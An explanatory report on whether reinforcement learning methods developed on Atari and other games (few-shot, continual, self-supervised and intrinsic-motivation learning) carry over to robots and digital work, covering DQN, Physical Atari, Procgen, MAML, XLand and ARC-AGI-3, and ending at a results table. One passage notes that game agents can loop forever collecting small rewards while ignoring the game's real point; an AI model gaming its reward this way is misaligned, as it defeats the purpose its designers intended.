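# Whether few-shot, continual, self-supervised and intrinsically motivated learning can scale from video games to real-world complexity

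## The question and the four methods

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes an environment, acts in it, and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. Researchers developed much of the field using video games. They also used games for much of the early work on four ways of learning that each address a weakness of plain reinforcement learning: few-shot learning, continual learning, self-supervised learning and intrinsic motivation. All four have had successes in games, but it is much less clear what those successes imply about a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen or a program doing an accountant's work.

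### How an agent learns one game

In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, earning points for each brick hit. People learn it quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall, as *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) points out. A reinforcement learning agent starts without that knowledge. It receives the screen image, the score and a list of joystick actions, without being told what any of the actions does.

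In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent that learned from those inputs alone. It takes the last four frames as input, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving, and each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in grey. For each joystick action, a neural network estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Early in training it moves at random, and over the first million frames the share of random moves falls to one in ten. The rule for choosing an action from the frames is called the agent's policy.

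In symbols, the network estimates

$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\right]$$

where $s$ is what the agent has seen, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward at each step, $\pi$ the policy, and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. DQN's discount is 0.99 and it makes 15 decisions a second, so a point that lies 100 decisions away, not quite seven seconds, is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

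The true value of $Q^*$ is unknown, so training moves each estimate towards a target of $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next screen. In Breakout, when the ball breaks a brick, the estimate rises for the moment just before the hit, then for the paddle movement before that, and so on backwards. Two techniques keep the estimates from diverging. The agent stores its last million frames and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar. It also computes its targets with an older copy of the network that is updated only at intervals. Trained this way, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, a strategy that good human players also use.

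### Why games, and what the scores mean

DQN learned on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that gives Atari games a common interface and is described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The agent receives the screen, chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in score as its reward. The games are attractive mostly for practical reasons. They run at 60 frames a second for a person, but the emulator (a program that imitates the console) can manage up to 6,000. At that speed, the emulator alone could get through the roughly 38 days of play DQN needed per game in a little over nine hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) put training at roughly a week on one graphics processor, including the network's own computation. An experimenter can also save a game and return to the same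 instant repeatedly, and an agent that plays badly does no damage. The games also come with scores, which commercial designers defined long before any researcher had an algorithm to favour.

Bellemare and his co-authors hoped to go beyond Atari. Once agents had mastered one console, researchers could move to the next, with each console serving as a "natural stepping stone toward general real-world competency". This report examines roughly that claim.

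The 2015 result made it look plausible. Mnih and colleagues ran the same algorithm, with the same settings, on 49 games. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached at least 75% of the score of a professional games tester, which was their threshold for "human-level". To compare games whose scores run on wildly different scales, they used what the field now calls the human-normalised score:

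$$\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

A normalised score of 0 means the agent plays no better than random button-pressing, and 1, or 100%, means it matches the human tester. Van Hasselt and colleagues report DQN's scores from a test in which each game began at a position taken from an expert's play. In Breakout, random play scored 1.6, the human 27.9 and DQN 303.9, so DQN's normalised score is 302.3 / 26.3, or about 1,149%. In Alien, a maze game, random play scored 128.3, the human 6,371.3 and DQN 570.2, which gives 7%. The average of the two is 578%, which is far from DQN's score in either game. Averages over dozens of games have the same defect, so many researchers also report the median.

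The human baseline has hardly changed since. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its human reference scores from the DQN work. Those scores come from one tester who practised each game for about two hours, so they are not an upper limit on performance. By 2020 agents had passed them on every game in the standard set. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares agents with human world records instead. The best agent it lists, LBC, averages over 11,000% when the tester's scores are set at 100%, but about 77% when the world records are.

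### Four weaknesses and four remedies

The first weakness is the amount of data needed. DQN played each game for 38 days, about 450 times as long as the human tester practised. **Few-shot learning** means learning a new task from a handful of examples or attempts, as a person might join an unfamiliar card game after watching two hands. One version, in-context learning, puts the examples in the model's input and leaves the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Atari 100k is a related but less demanding test that allows an agent 100,000 decisions per game. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) converts that to just under two hours of play, about as much practice as the tester had.

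DeepMind also trained a new DQN network for each of the 49 games, whereas a person might learn them all. **Continual learning** means learning from a changing stream of tasks or data while keeping earlier skills and the ability to learn more. Someone who learns to drive a van can still ride a bicycle. Neural networks often fail at this because the same weights serve both the old task and the new one, and training on the new task changes them to suit it. The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of the old skill. A less well-known problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Freezing the weights to prevent forgetting also makes the network less able to learn.

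**Self-supervised learning** addresses dependence on labels, the answers that people attach to data (such as "this picture shows a cup"). It trains a network to predict a hidden part of the data, or the part that comes next, so the data itself supplies the correct answer. In the same way, a child who sees a ball roll behind a sofa can check her guess about where it will come out without a teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't use labels in quite this sense, but it does depend on a score that somebody had to define. That score is only one number per step, while DQN's input has more than 28,000 pixel values. Prediction lets the network learn from those pixels too. A network that learns to predict what the agent will observe after a given action (such as the next Breakout screen if the paddle moves left) is a world model, and an agent can use one to try out actions before taking them.

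The last weakness appears when reward is rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, an agent that presses buttons at random almost never earns a point, so it has nothing to learn from, and DQN failed at the game in 2015. Using more computation to pursue the same score didn't obviously help. Bellemare and colleagues let search programs use the emulator as a perfect model of the future. The programs beat the learning agents and simple baselines of the day on 49 of 55 games, but four of the six exceptions were games with sparse rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge. **Intrinsic motivation** replaces or supplements the score with a reward that the agent computes from its own experience, such as the novelty of a screen or how fast its predictions are improving. A toddler who opens every kitchen cupboard without being praised for it is an everyday example.

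Success with one method does not guarantee success with another. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Parisi and Kanan, 2019) notes that methods for learning a task from a single example do not prevent a system from forgetting earlier tasks.

### Generalising is not scaling

Arguments about whether these methods "work outside games" often run together two questions that can have opposite answers.

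A trained agent generalises when it performs in environments or tasks it did not meet in training. Experimenters usually test this in a held-out environment, a game, room or robot setting that they use only for testing. The test is hard because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it is used. Sim-to-real transfer, in which engineers train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, is an especially demanding case.

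The other concerns a learning method. A method scales if it keeps improving, on tasks of growing variety and difficulty, as data, computation or experience grows. The agent may start from scratch on each task. The original Arcade Learning Environment protocol tested methods this way. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their algorithms on five "training" games and evaluated them on 50 "test" games. These labels can mislead, because a learning agent still practiced each test game for 5,000 episodes before it was evaluated. The results are therefore evidence about the algorithm, but they leave open what a trained Breakout agent would do if someone changed the game.

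*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars were stopped. In Pong, the opponent's paddle was frozen while the ball travelled towards the agent. Trained agents then missed the ball, because they had learned to infer its height from the opponent's paddle. More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a variation. They scored higher on the variation in 13 games, and their scores fell markedly only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from pixels, lost over half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

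The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents played with fixed networks. IMPALA's average across a wider set of variations also stayed above the human reference. Still, the result strongly suggests that these methods failed to generalise, even though they had scaled well across the whole Atari collection.

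How much such a failure matters depends on how much time and human work retraining takes. In an emulator, an agent that cannot cope with a new maze can learn it from scratch in about a week on one graphics processor. A physical robot cannot compress 38 days of practice into less time, and it needs a person to pick up the objects it drops.

### Two kinds of real world

"Real-world complexity" also covers two different things. Physical complexity includes the friction, wear, bad lighting and slipping objects that a robot has to handle. Digital complexity arises when a program does office or engineering work on a computer, where the tasks are long, the instructions vague and the range of possible actions very large. Digital work keeps some of the conveniences of a game, since an experimenter can copy a file system, restore it and run a thousand attempts at once, but it usually lacks a trustworthy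 score. Good results in one kind are weak evidence about the other, and a forecast about "the real world" is hard to check unless it specifies which kind.

Forecasters care because they have used Atari games as milestones since at least 2017, when the public forecasting site Metaculus posted *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge*. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the same site, includes the condition that a system explore all 24 rooms of that game after less than 100 hours of play. If skill at games does not carry over to tasks outside them, forecast dates based on such milestones are less informative than they appear.

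Early doubts about the benchmark came from people who had built it. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observed that the emulator was fully deterministic, meaning that each game began in the same state and the same actions always had the same results. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses, without looking at the screen. They also warned that a high score need not indicate progress in AI, because in some games an agent can circle forever collecting small rewards and ignore what a human player would regard as the point of the game. With only 60 games in the standard suite, the field as a whole might also tune its methods to those games.

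Memorisation alone can't explain DQN's performance, because the agent still scored 1,149% on Breakout when it started from positions in a human's play. Machado and his colleagues nevertheless added randomness through "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agents that Blüml's group tested still learned shortcuts, even though they had trained with sticky actions at a repeat probability of one in four.

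A broader version of the complaint is that test environments leave out what makes reality hard. In 2019, Parisi and Kanan argued that the data researchers used to evaluate continual learning did not reflect the richness and uncertainty of what an agent would encounter in the world. The creators of the Atari platform had a partial answer. Their games contain many difficulties that no researcher would have thought to include (predicting the paddle in Pong, for instance, requires knowledge of the last 18 actions), and they took this to resemble the unexpected complexity of problems that people face. That seems right, but the complexity is limited by a console with 128 bytes of memory.

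## What physical and open environments demand that games do not

An Atari emulator removes many of the difficulties of acting in the world. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles that people repeatedly met when they tried to use reinforcement learning in working products. An agent may have to learn from old logs, or from very few attempts. It may have to handle many sensors and motors at once, respect safety limits, cope with hidden or changing conditions, pursue a goal that nobody has stated clearly, explain itself to its operators, decide in real time, and tolerate delays. The paper's examples include data-centre cooling and recommender systems as well as robots, and many of these systems had no usable simulator.

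A year later, in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured how much these obstacles hurt performance. They added eight of the nine (all but explanation) to four simulated tasks: a cart that must swing a pole upright, a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a humanoid. They trained two of the leading algorithms of the time on each task. Because the tasks were simulated, the results isolate the effect of each obstacle but don't show how a real robot would perform.

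### How much experience one machine can collect

The standard training budget for an Atari agent is 200 million frames. At the speed at which a person plays, that comes to

$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000\ \text{frames}}{60\ \text{frames per second}}\approx 3.33\ \text{million seconds}\approx 926\ \text{hours}\approx 39\ \text{days}$$

for one game on one machine, which is where DQN's 38 days come from. Playing DQN's 49 games one after another would take more than five years. Researchers avoid the wait by running many fast emulators at once, but there is often only one copy of a physical system, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues pointed out. In advertising or drug treatment, a single step can last months.

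*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to play Atari games using a camera pointed at a screen and motors that moved a real joystick. Each training run lasted 600,000 camera frames at 30 a second, or about five and a half hours. The game ran at 60 frames a second, so the robot experienced 1.2 million game frames per run, 0.6% of the 200 million that an emulator agent normally gets for one game. Matching that would take 167 runs back to back.

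This robot is unusually easy to keep busy because it can play all night unattended. A robot that needs an attendant, and so works 40 hours a week, would take 23 weeks to collect 926 hours. A fleet would be faster, but someone has to buy and maintain each robot.

### A clock that keeps running

The emulator pauses until the agent chooses an action, so taking a second rather than a millisecond to decide doesn't affect the score. With a physical robot, the ball keeps moving while the network chooses an action and while it learns. The Physical Atari agent sends each action as soon as it has chosen one, then updates its network before the next observation arrives.

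In a physical environment, an agent can't speed the task up to gather more data or slow it down to plan further ahead. To imitate a computer that is too slow for its job, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made their simulated agents repeat each action for several steps. Performance generally fell as the number of repeats increased. The four-legged walker held up better than the cart or the two-legged walker, even though it has more joints to control, probably because a body on four legs is stable and doesn't fall over between decisions.

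Delay is a problem even when the agent decides instantly. On the Physical Atari rig, about 165 milliseconds pass between the computer drawing an image and the joystick registering the response, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This delay is comparable to human reaction time and lasts ten frames of the game, so in Pong the agent has to move the paddle according to where the ball will be ten frames later. One remedy is to give the agent a record of its recent actions, including those that have yet to take effect. Researchers had already used a similar method for a robot vehicle with slow brakes, and the Physical Atari network receives a running summary of recent actions.

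In the 2020 simulations, delaying rewards did less harm than delaying actions or observations. Action or observation delays of up to 20 steps lowered performance, whereas reward delays had a large effect only at around 100 steps, except on the humanoid. An agent can eventually credit a late reward to the right action, but a late observation makes it act on outdated information. Delays can be far longer outside robotics; a doctor, for example, may wait months to see a treatment's effect.

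### No restart and no scoreboard

An Atari game restarts when the agent loses, but a robot that knocks a cup behind the counter collects data about an empty counter until somebody fetches the cup. The list of nine does not include this need for resets. The 2020 experiments were divided into episodes that restarted after a limited number of steps, so they did not test learning without resets.

They did capture a related one. A physical system usually has no separate practice area, so everything the agent does while learning counts. The group therefore measured regret, the reward lost on the way to competence:

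$$\text{regret}=\frac{1}{R^*}\left(K R^*-\sum_{i=0}^{K}R_i\right)$$

Here $R^*$ is the average reward per episode of the best final policy, $R_i$ is the reward the agent earned in episode $i$, and $K$ is the episode at which its performance settled. A regret of 500 means that the agent lost the equivalent of 500 good episodes. Atari scores do not include this loss; DQN's score on Breakout, for example, measures only the trained agent and does not count the weeks of bad play before it.

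Games also tell the agent how it is doing. The owner of a robot arm wants it to complete the task, but also to work fast, save energy and avoid wear, and often has no settled view of how to trade these off. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried the simplest solution, a weighted sum:

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{safety}}$$

where $r_{\text{safety}}$ counts the safety limits that the agent respected at that step. Raising $\alpha$ soon reduced the violations, but too high a value ruined the task. The arithmetic is trivial, and it leaves a person to pick $\alpha$.

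Physical Atari still has a ready-made score, which a kitchen does not provide. The screen shows square machine-readable markers beside the game picture that change whenever the player gains or loses points, and software reads the reward from these markers in the camera image.

### Hidden faults, drift and damage

An agent can tell which way a Breakout ball is moving from four frames, but no number of frames will show it the wear inside a joint, the deposits in a pipe or the mood of someone using a website. These hidden causes look like noise to the agent, because repeating an action in what appears to be the same situation gives a different result. Sensors also fail, either freezing at their last reading or dropping out and sending a default value. Both faults lowered scores markedly in the 2020 tests. Brief dropouts were worse than brief freezes, presumably because a slightly old reading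 is still roughly right.

Conditions also drift. A pump, for example, loses efficiency until somebody replaces it. In tests, many trained policies failed completely when the length of a pole or the friction of the ground changed. Agents could also be trained under varied conditions, but they learned more slowly as the variation widened. An agent could instead keep learning after deployment, but it would risk forgetting what it had learned and losing plasticity.

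Mistakes can break the machine or hurt someone. The usual formal treatment is to maximise reward $R(\pi)$ subject to limits,

$$\max_\pi R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^k(\pi)\le V_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K$$

where each $C^k$ measures one kind of cost, such as excessive joint speed, and $V_k$ is the most that the operator will accept. The formula assumes that somebody has written the limits down. Often nobody has, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues noted, and logs from the existing controller contain few violations to learn from.

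Logs are still attractive because an agent can learn from them without breaking anything. In the 2020 tests, however, one of the two standard algorithms learned nothing useful from logs on any of the four bodies. A method designed to learn from logs did reasonably well on the two-legged and four-legged walkers but failed on the cart and the humanoid.

A robot that only moves a joystick can still damage itself. During development, the Physical Atari machine shook its screws loose and wore out its plastic gears. Its movements were so violent that it also wore out the joystick, a model that people use for long periods without trouble. The builders switched to metal gears and smoother motion, and they added a fixed reflex. If the current in a motor passes 1,200 milliamps, software halts the movement and cuts power to the joint for a millisecond. The 2019 list warned against relying on such a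 fallback controller. The reflex seems to have been enough for a machine that can damage only itself, and the robots then ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

The most worrying result of 2020 came from combining obstacles that did little harm individually. In the "easy" combination, actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors had a 1% chance of freezing or dropping out for a single step, a little noise was added, and the body varied slightly. The table gives the average scores of D4PG, the better of the two algorithms on most of these tests.

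| Task | No obstacles | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Neither algorithm was designed to handle these obstacles, so the table is a poor guide to what a specialised method could do. It does show why solving the listed problems separately may not be enough.

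### Physical Atari: the same games through a camera and a joystick

Physical Atari adds some of these obstacles to a task the field already understands. Keen Technologies, whose team includes the programmer John Carmack and the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, developed it. One small device runs the game and shows it on a five-inch display. A robot made of 3D-printed parts and three motors works an unmodified Atari joystick, and a desktop computer connected to a camera runs the agent. The whole rig costs less than $1,000 to build.

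The agent is related to DQN. It estimates future reward from 128-by-128-pixel images and learns from stored experience, but part of every training batch comes from its most recent experience. Javed and colleagues trained it from scratch on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, using the same settings throughout and at least four runs per game, and it improved on all six. The runs took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. Because the agent's experience is continuous, the researchers reported average reward per step and gave no human-normalised scores. The results therefore show that the agent learned, but its performance is hard to compare with DQN's.

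The team trained each policy for six hours, then tested it on the robot and joystick it had learned with and on a second set built to the same design. Every policy did worse on the second set, in all six games. Performance fell most in the games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle repeatedly moved in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball.

In a further test on Pong and Kangaroo, the agent kept learning after the switch, and its performance on the new body improved. Each game had only two or three runs, so the speed of recovery is uncertain, but the agent recovered within hours, which is a practical amount of retraining for a robot.

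If two copies of the same cheap robot differ enough to spoil a game of Pong, a policy trained only on a simulated body probably faces a larger mismatch when it controls a real one. The researchers use this argument to support letting robots keep learning while they operate, and the evidence gives it limited support. However, they changed the robot and the joystick together, so the experiment doesn't identify which small difference made performance worse. Better motor calibration might prevent some of that decline.

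The task in Physical Atari is also still an Atari game. The agent chooses among the same 18 joystick actions, and software uses markers at the corners of the screen to crop and straighten the image of the game wherever the camera stands. The camera's focus and exposure are fixed. Physical Atari tests how an agent handles real-time play, delay and small differences between bodies, but not how it handles dropped cups, undefined goals or unfamiliar rooms.

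### Many rare cases, and how many levels an agent needs

A factory needs its controller to work on every robot, and a good average can hide one machine that keeps failing. The 2019 list therefore recommended looking at the worst cases as well as the mean. This is hard in open environments because unusual situations are individually rare but so numerous that an agent will constantly meet some that were absent from its training. Games can help show how much variety an agent must see before it copes with new cases.

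*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that agents trained on a fixed set of arcade levels overfitted, meaning they learned those particular levels and did badly on others. Having a program generate new levels during training helped, but agents could then overfit to the kind of level the program produced.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple games in which a program generates new layouts, graphics and objects for each level. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels they had not seen. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar levels.

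In another of their experiments, the agent always played the same levels in the same order and went back to the first whenever it failed, roughly as in an Atari game. It became competent on the early levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, its performance collapsed, because it had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. The training score alone would not have revealed this, because it rose steadily.

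Larger networks learned faster and generalised better, while the small network used for DQN almost completely failed to train on such varied levels. Past a certain number of training levels, adding more also raised the score on the training levels, which suggests that variety can be useful for training agents as well as testing them.

That variety took little effort to produce because a computer could generate it. Training on one Procgen game ran for 200 million steps, a number the Procgen paper calls arbitrary and takes from Atari practice, and needed about 24 hours of GPU time. A robot making 15 decisions a second, as DQN did, would need 154 days to complete the same number of steps. A household robot may need more or fewer than 10,000 kitchens, but spending even one hour in each of that many would take almost 14 months without a break.

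Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the generalization gap persists with algorithms developed since 2019, at least for agents that learn a game from scratch. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random button-pressing on eight ProcGen games. After a short training run on 200 levels, agents clearly beat random play on unseen levels in five of the games, but not in Heist. With longer training and a different set-up, agents succeeded on about 69% of the Heist levels used for training, compared with 35% for random play. On unseen Heist levels they did no better than random play, succeeding on 30% compared with 32%.

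This is a preprint by one independent researcher with little computing power, and its agents were weak by Procgen standards. But Keshari notes that OpenAI's own curve for the easy version of Heist also ended near the level of random play. On unseen levels of Miner, agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, but the same networks scored below random play when they always took the most probable action. A reported gap can therefore depend on how agents select actions during testing, and nine of the 11 research codebases that Keshari checked for this did not explicitly set that at test time.

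Building some human knowledge into the agent helps, up to a point. Most pixel-based agents failed on the simplified Atari games of Blüml and colleagues, who also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw image. Changes of colour barely affected these agents. One type, which uses decision trees to choose its actions, lost only about 20% of its performance across all the variations. But most of the object-based agents still did much worse when the researchers changed how a game worked.

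## Learning a new task from a few examples

When a game changes, a person can learn the new version. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly people do this by having 300 people play a set of 90 small Atari-style games. People typically needed a few minutes, or several hundred actions, to learn a game and apply what they had learned to its later levels.

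The researchers tested Double DQN, a 2015 refinement of DQN, on the same games. In Zelda, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding fast-moving creatures. People can finish all the levels within 500 steps, whereas Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million. In Butterflies, it won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but never won the last one, because the policy it had learned failed when the obstacles changed shape slightly.

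Some learners get further and others get there faster, so Tsividis and colleagues combined the two in one measure of learning efficiency:

$$\kappa=\frac{w}{n}\times\frac{w}{t}$$

Here $w$ is the number of levels the player won, $n$ is the number of levels in the game, and $t$ is the number of steps the player took. A person who wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500, or 0.01. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. This is partly because such agents are still pressing buttons at random when most people have finished. They also start with no knowledge of objects, keys or doors, while the people had a lifetime of experience with them.

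### Knowledge that researchers build in

Tsividis and colleagues built an agent, EMPA, that starts with some of that knowledge. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. It also assumes that any game consists of types of object, rules for what happens when two types touch, and conditions for winning and losing. To learn a game, EMPA looks for the description that best explains what it has seen:

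$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\propto p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate description of the game, $s$ the sequence of screens so far and $a$ the actions taken. A description is more probable if it predicted those screens well and was plausible to begin with.

With ten types of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, but a single event can rule out a large share of them. If each event halved the number of candidates, about 125 events would leave only one. EMPA therefore plans how to cause events it hasn't seen yet, such as touching an unfamiliar object. It then simulates possible futures to find a way to win. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. With random moves instead of planned exploration, it failed badly in games where the player must complete several steps before learning how to win.

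EMPA describes games in a subset of a language that designers use to create games of this kind, so its candidate descriptions probably always included one that was close to correct. The result is good evidence that suitable prior knowledge can make learning hundreds or thousands of times faster. It is much weaker evidence that the same approach would work in a kitchen, because nobody has written a comparable language for describing kitchens.

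### Starting weights that adapt quickly

A network can instead acquire its prior knowledge by training on many related tasks, so that it gets better at learning the next one. Researchers call this meta-learning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a well-known method, MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough to learn a new task. It works as follows:

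1. Pick some tasks from a collection, and give each task its own copy of the current starting weights.
2. In the "inner" update, adjust each copy using a handful of examples from its task.
3. Test each adjusted copy on fresh examples from the same task.
4. In the "outer" update, change the original starting weights in the direction that would have lowered the errors on those tests. Then throw away the copies and begin again.

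In a simplified form of the notation in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2018), the inner and outer updates are

$$\theta_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the starting weights, $\theta_i$ for the copy adapted to task $i$, $L_i$ for the average error on that task, $N$ for the number of tasks, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the sizes of the steps. The fresh examples matter because a copy that had only memorised its handful would do badly on them. The outer update also has to account for how a change in $\theta$ would alter the inner step, so it needs the gradient of a gradient.

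A toy example with a single weight shows why the best starting point can differ from the best compromise. Task A has the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and task B has the error $2(\theta-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at 8, where the total error is smallest. From there, one inner step with $\alpha=0.25$ reaches the optimum for task B, but moves the weight for task A only from 8 to 6, leaving an error of 18. MAML would start at 0, which is already optimal for task A. Task B's error there is 200, but a single step moves the weight to 10 and removes the error.

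MAML prepares a network only for tasks that resemble those in its training collection. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the tasks of one domain as the training examples, and rapid adaptation within that domain as the skill learned from them. The formulas do not reward adapting to tasks outside that domain. The network also learns a new task from a few examples only after outer updates that may have used thousands of other tasks.

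### Adapting through memory

A network can also adapt while its weights stay fixed, provided it has a memory. At every step it combines that memory with what it now observes and with the result of its last action:

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

where $h$ is the memory, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Training changes the weights $\theta$ slowly, over a great many tasks, to increase the total reward that the agent collects across several attempts at each task. When the agent later meets a new task, only $h$ changes.

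Suppose one of three levers opens a door, and the agent gets two attempts with one pull in each. If it pulls the same lever both times, it opens the door an average of 2/3 times over the two attempts. If it remembers the first result, repeating a success and switching after a failure, the average rises to 1. Training therefore favours weights that produce the second behaviour, and the network learns a procedure for experimenting that nobody programmed. In-context learning in a language model works similarly, with the text in the model's input serving as the memory.

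DeepMind applied this idea on a large scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the tasks (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). Each task combines a game with a world and a set of co-players. Games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and the software can alter the worlds gradually to produce different physical challenges.

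*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended XLand with "production rules", which specify how objects change into other objects. An agent that doesn't know the rules has to discover them by experiment, and some tasks also require it to use tools or divide the work with a partner. The Adaptive Agent (AdA) gets one or more trials at each task. The environment resets between trials but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it discovered in earlier trials.

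AdA could adapt to new XLand tasks within a few trials, which is much closer to human speed than Double DQN's hundreds of thousands of steps. But all of those tasks, including the held-out ones, fell within XLand's range of games, worlds and rules. AdA had practised finding out which of XLand's possible rules applied, so these results don't show whether it could adapt to an environment with another kind of rule, or to a robot with worn gears.

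### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Large language models get most of their prior knowledge from text, so they can help test whether fast learning needs practice on similar games. The main current test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

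The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the other games in the set. They left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures so that players could rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall. The first level of each game serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called the "semi-private" set.

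Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test, and doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

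The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. For each completed level, it is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. This is the formula in *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software. (The foundation's paper prints the square outside the bracket, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.) An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

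Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1\times 1+2\times 0.25+3\times 0.0625}{1+2+3+4+5}=\frac{1.6875}{15}\approx 11\%$$

If it had been as efficient as people on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. A system can therefore score only 11% despite a good deal of successful play.

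Scores rose fast during 2026. The best model at the benchmark's release in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the standard set-up, and 99.9% on a second set-up that gave it better access to its own earlier reasoning. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't specify the set-up behind each figure.

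| Month in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
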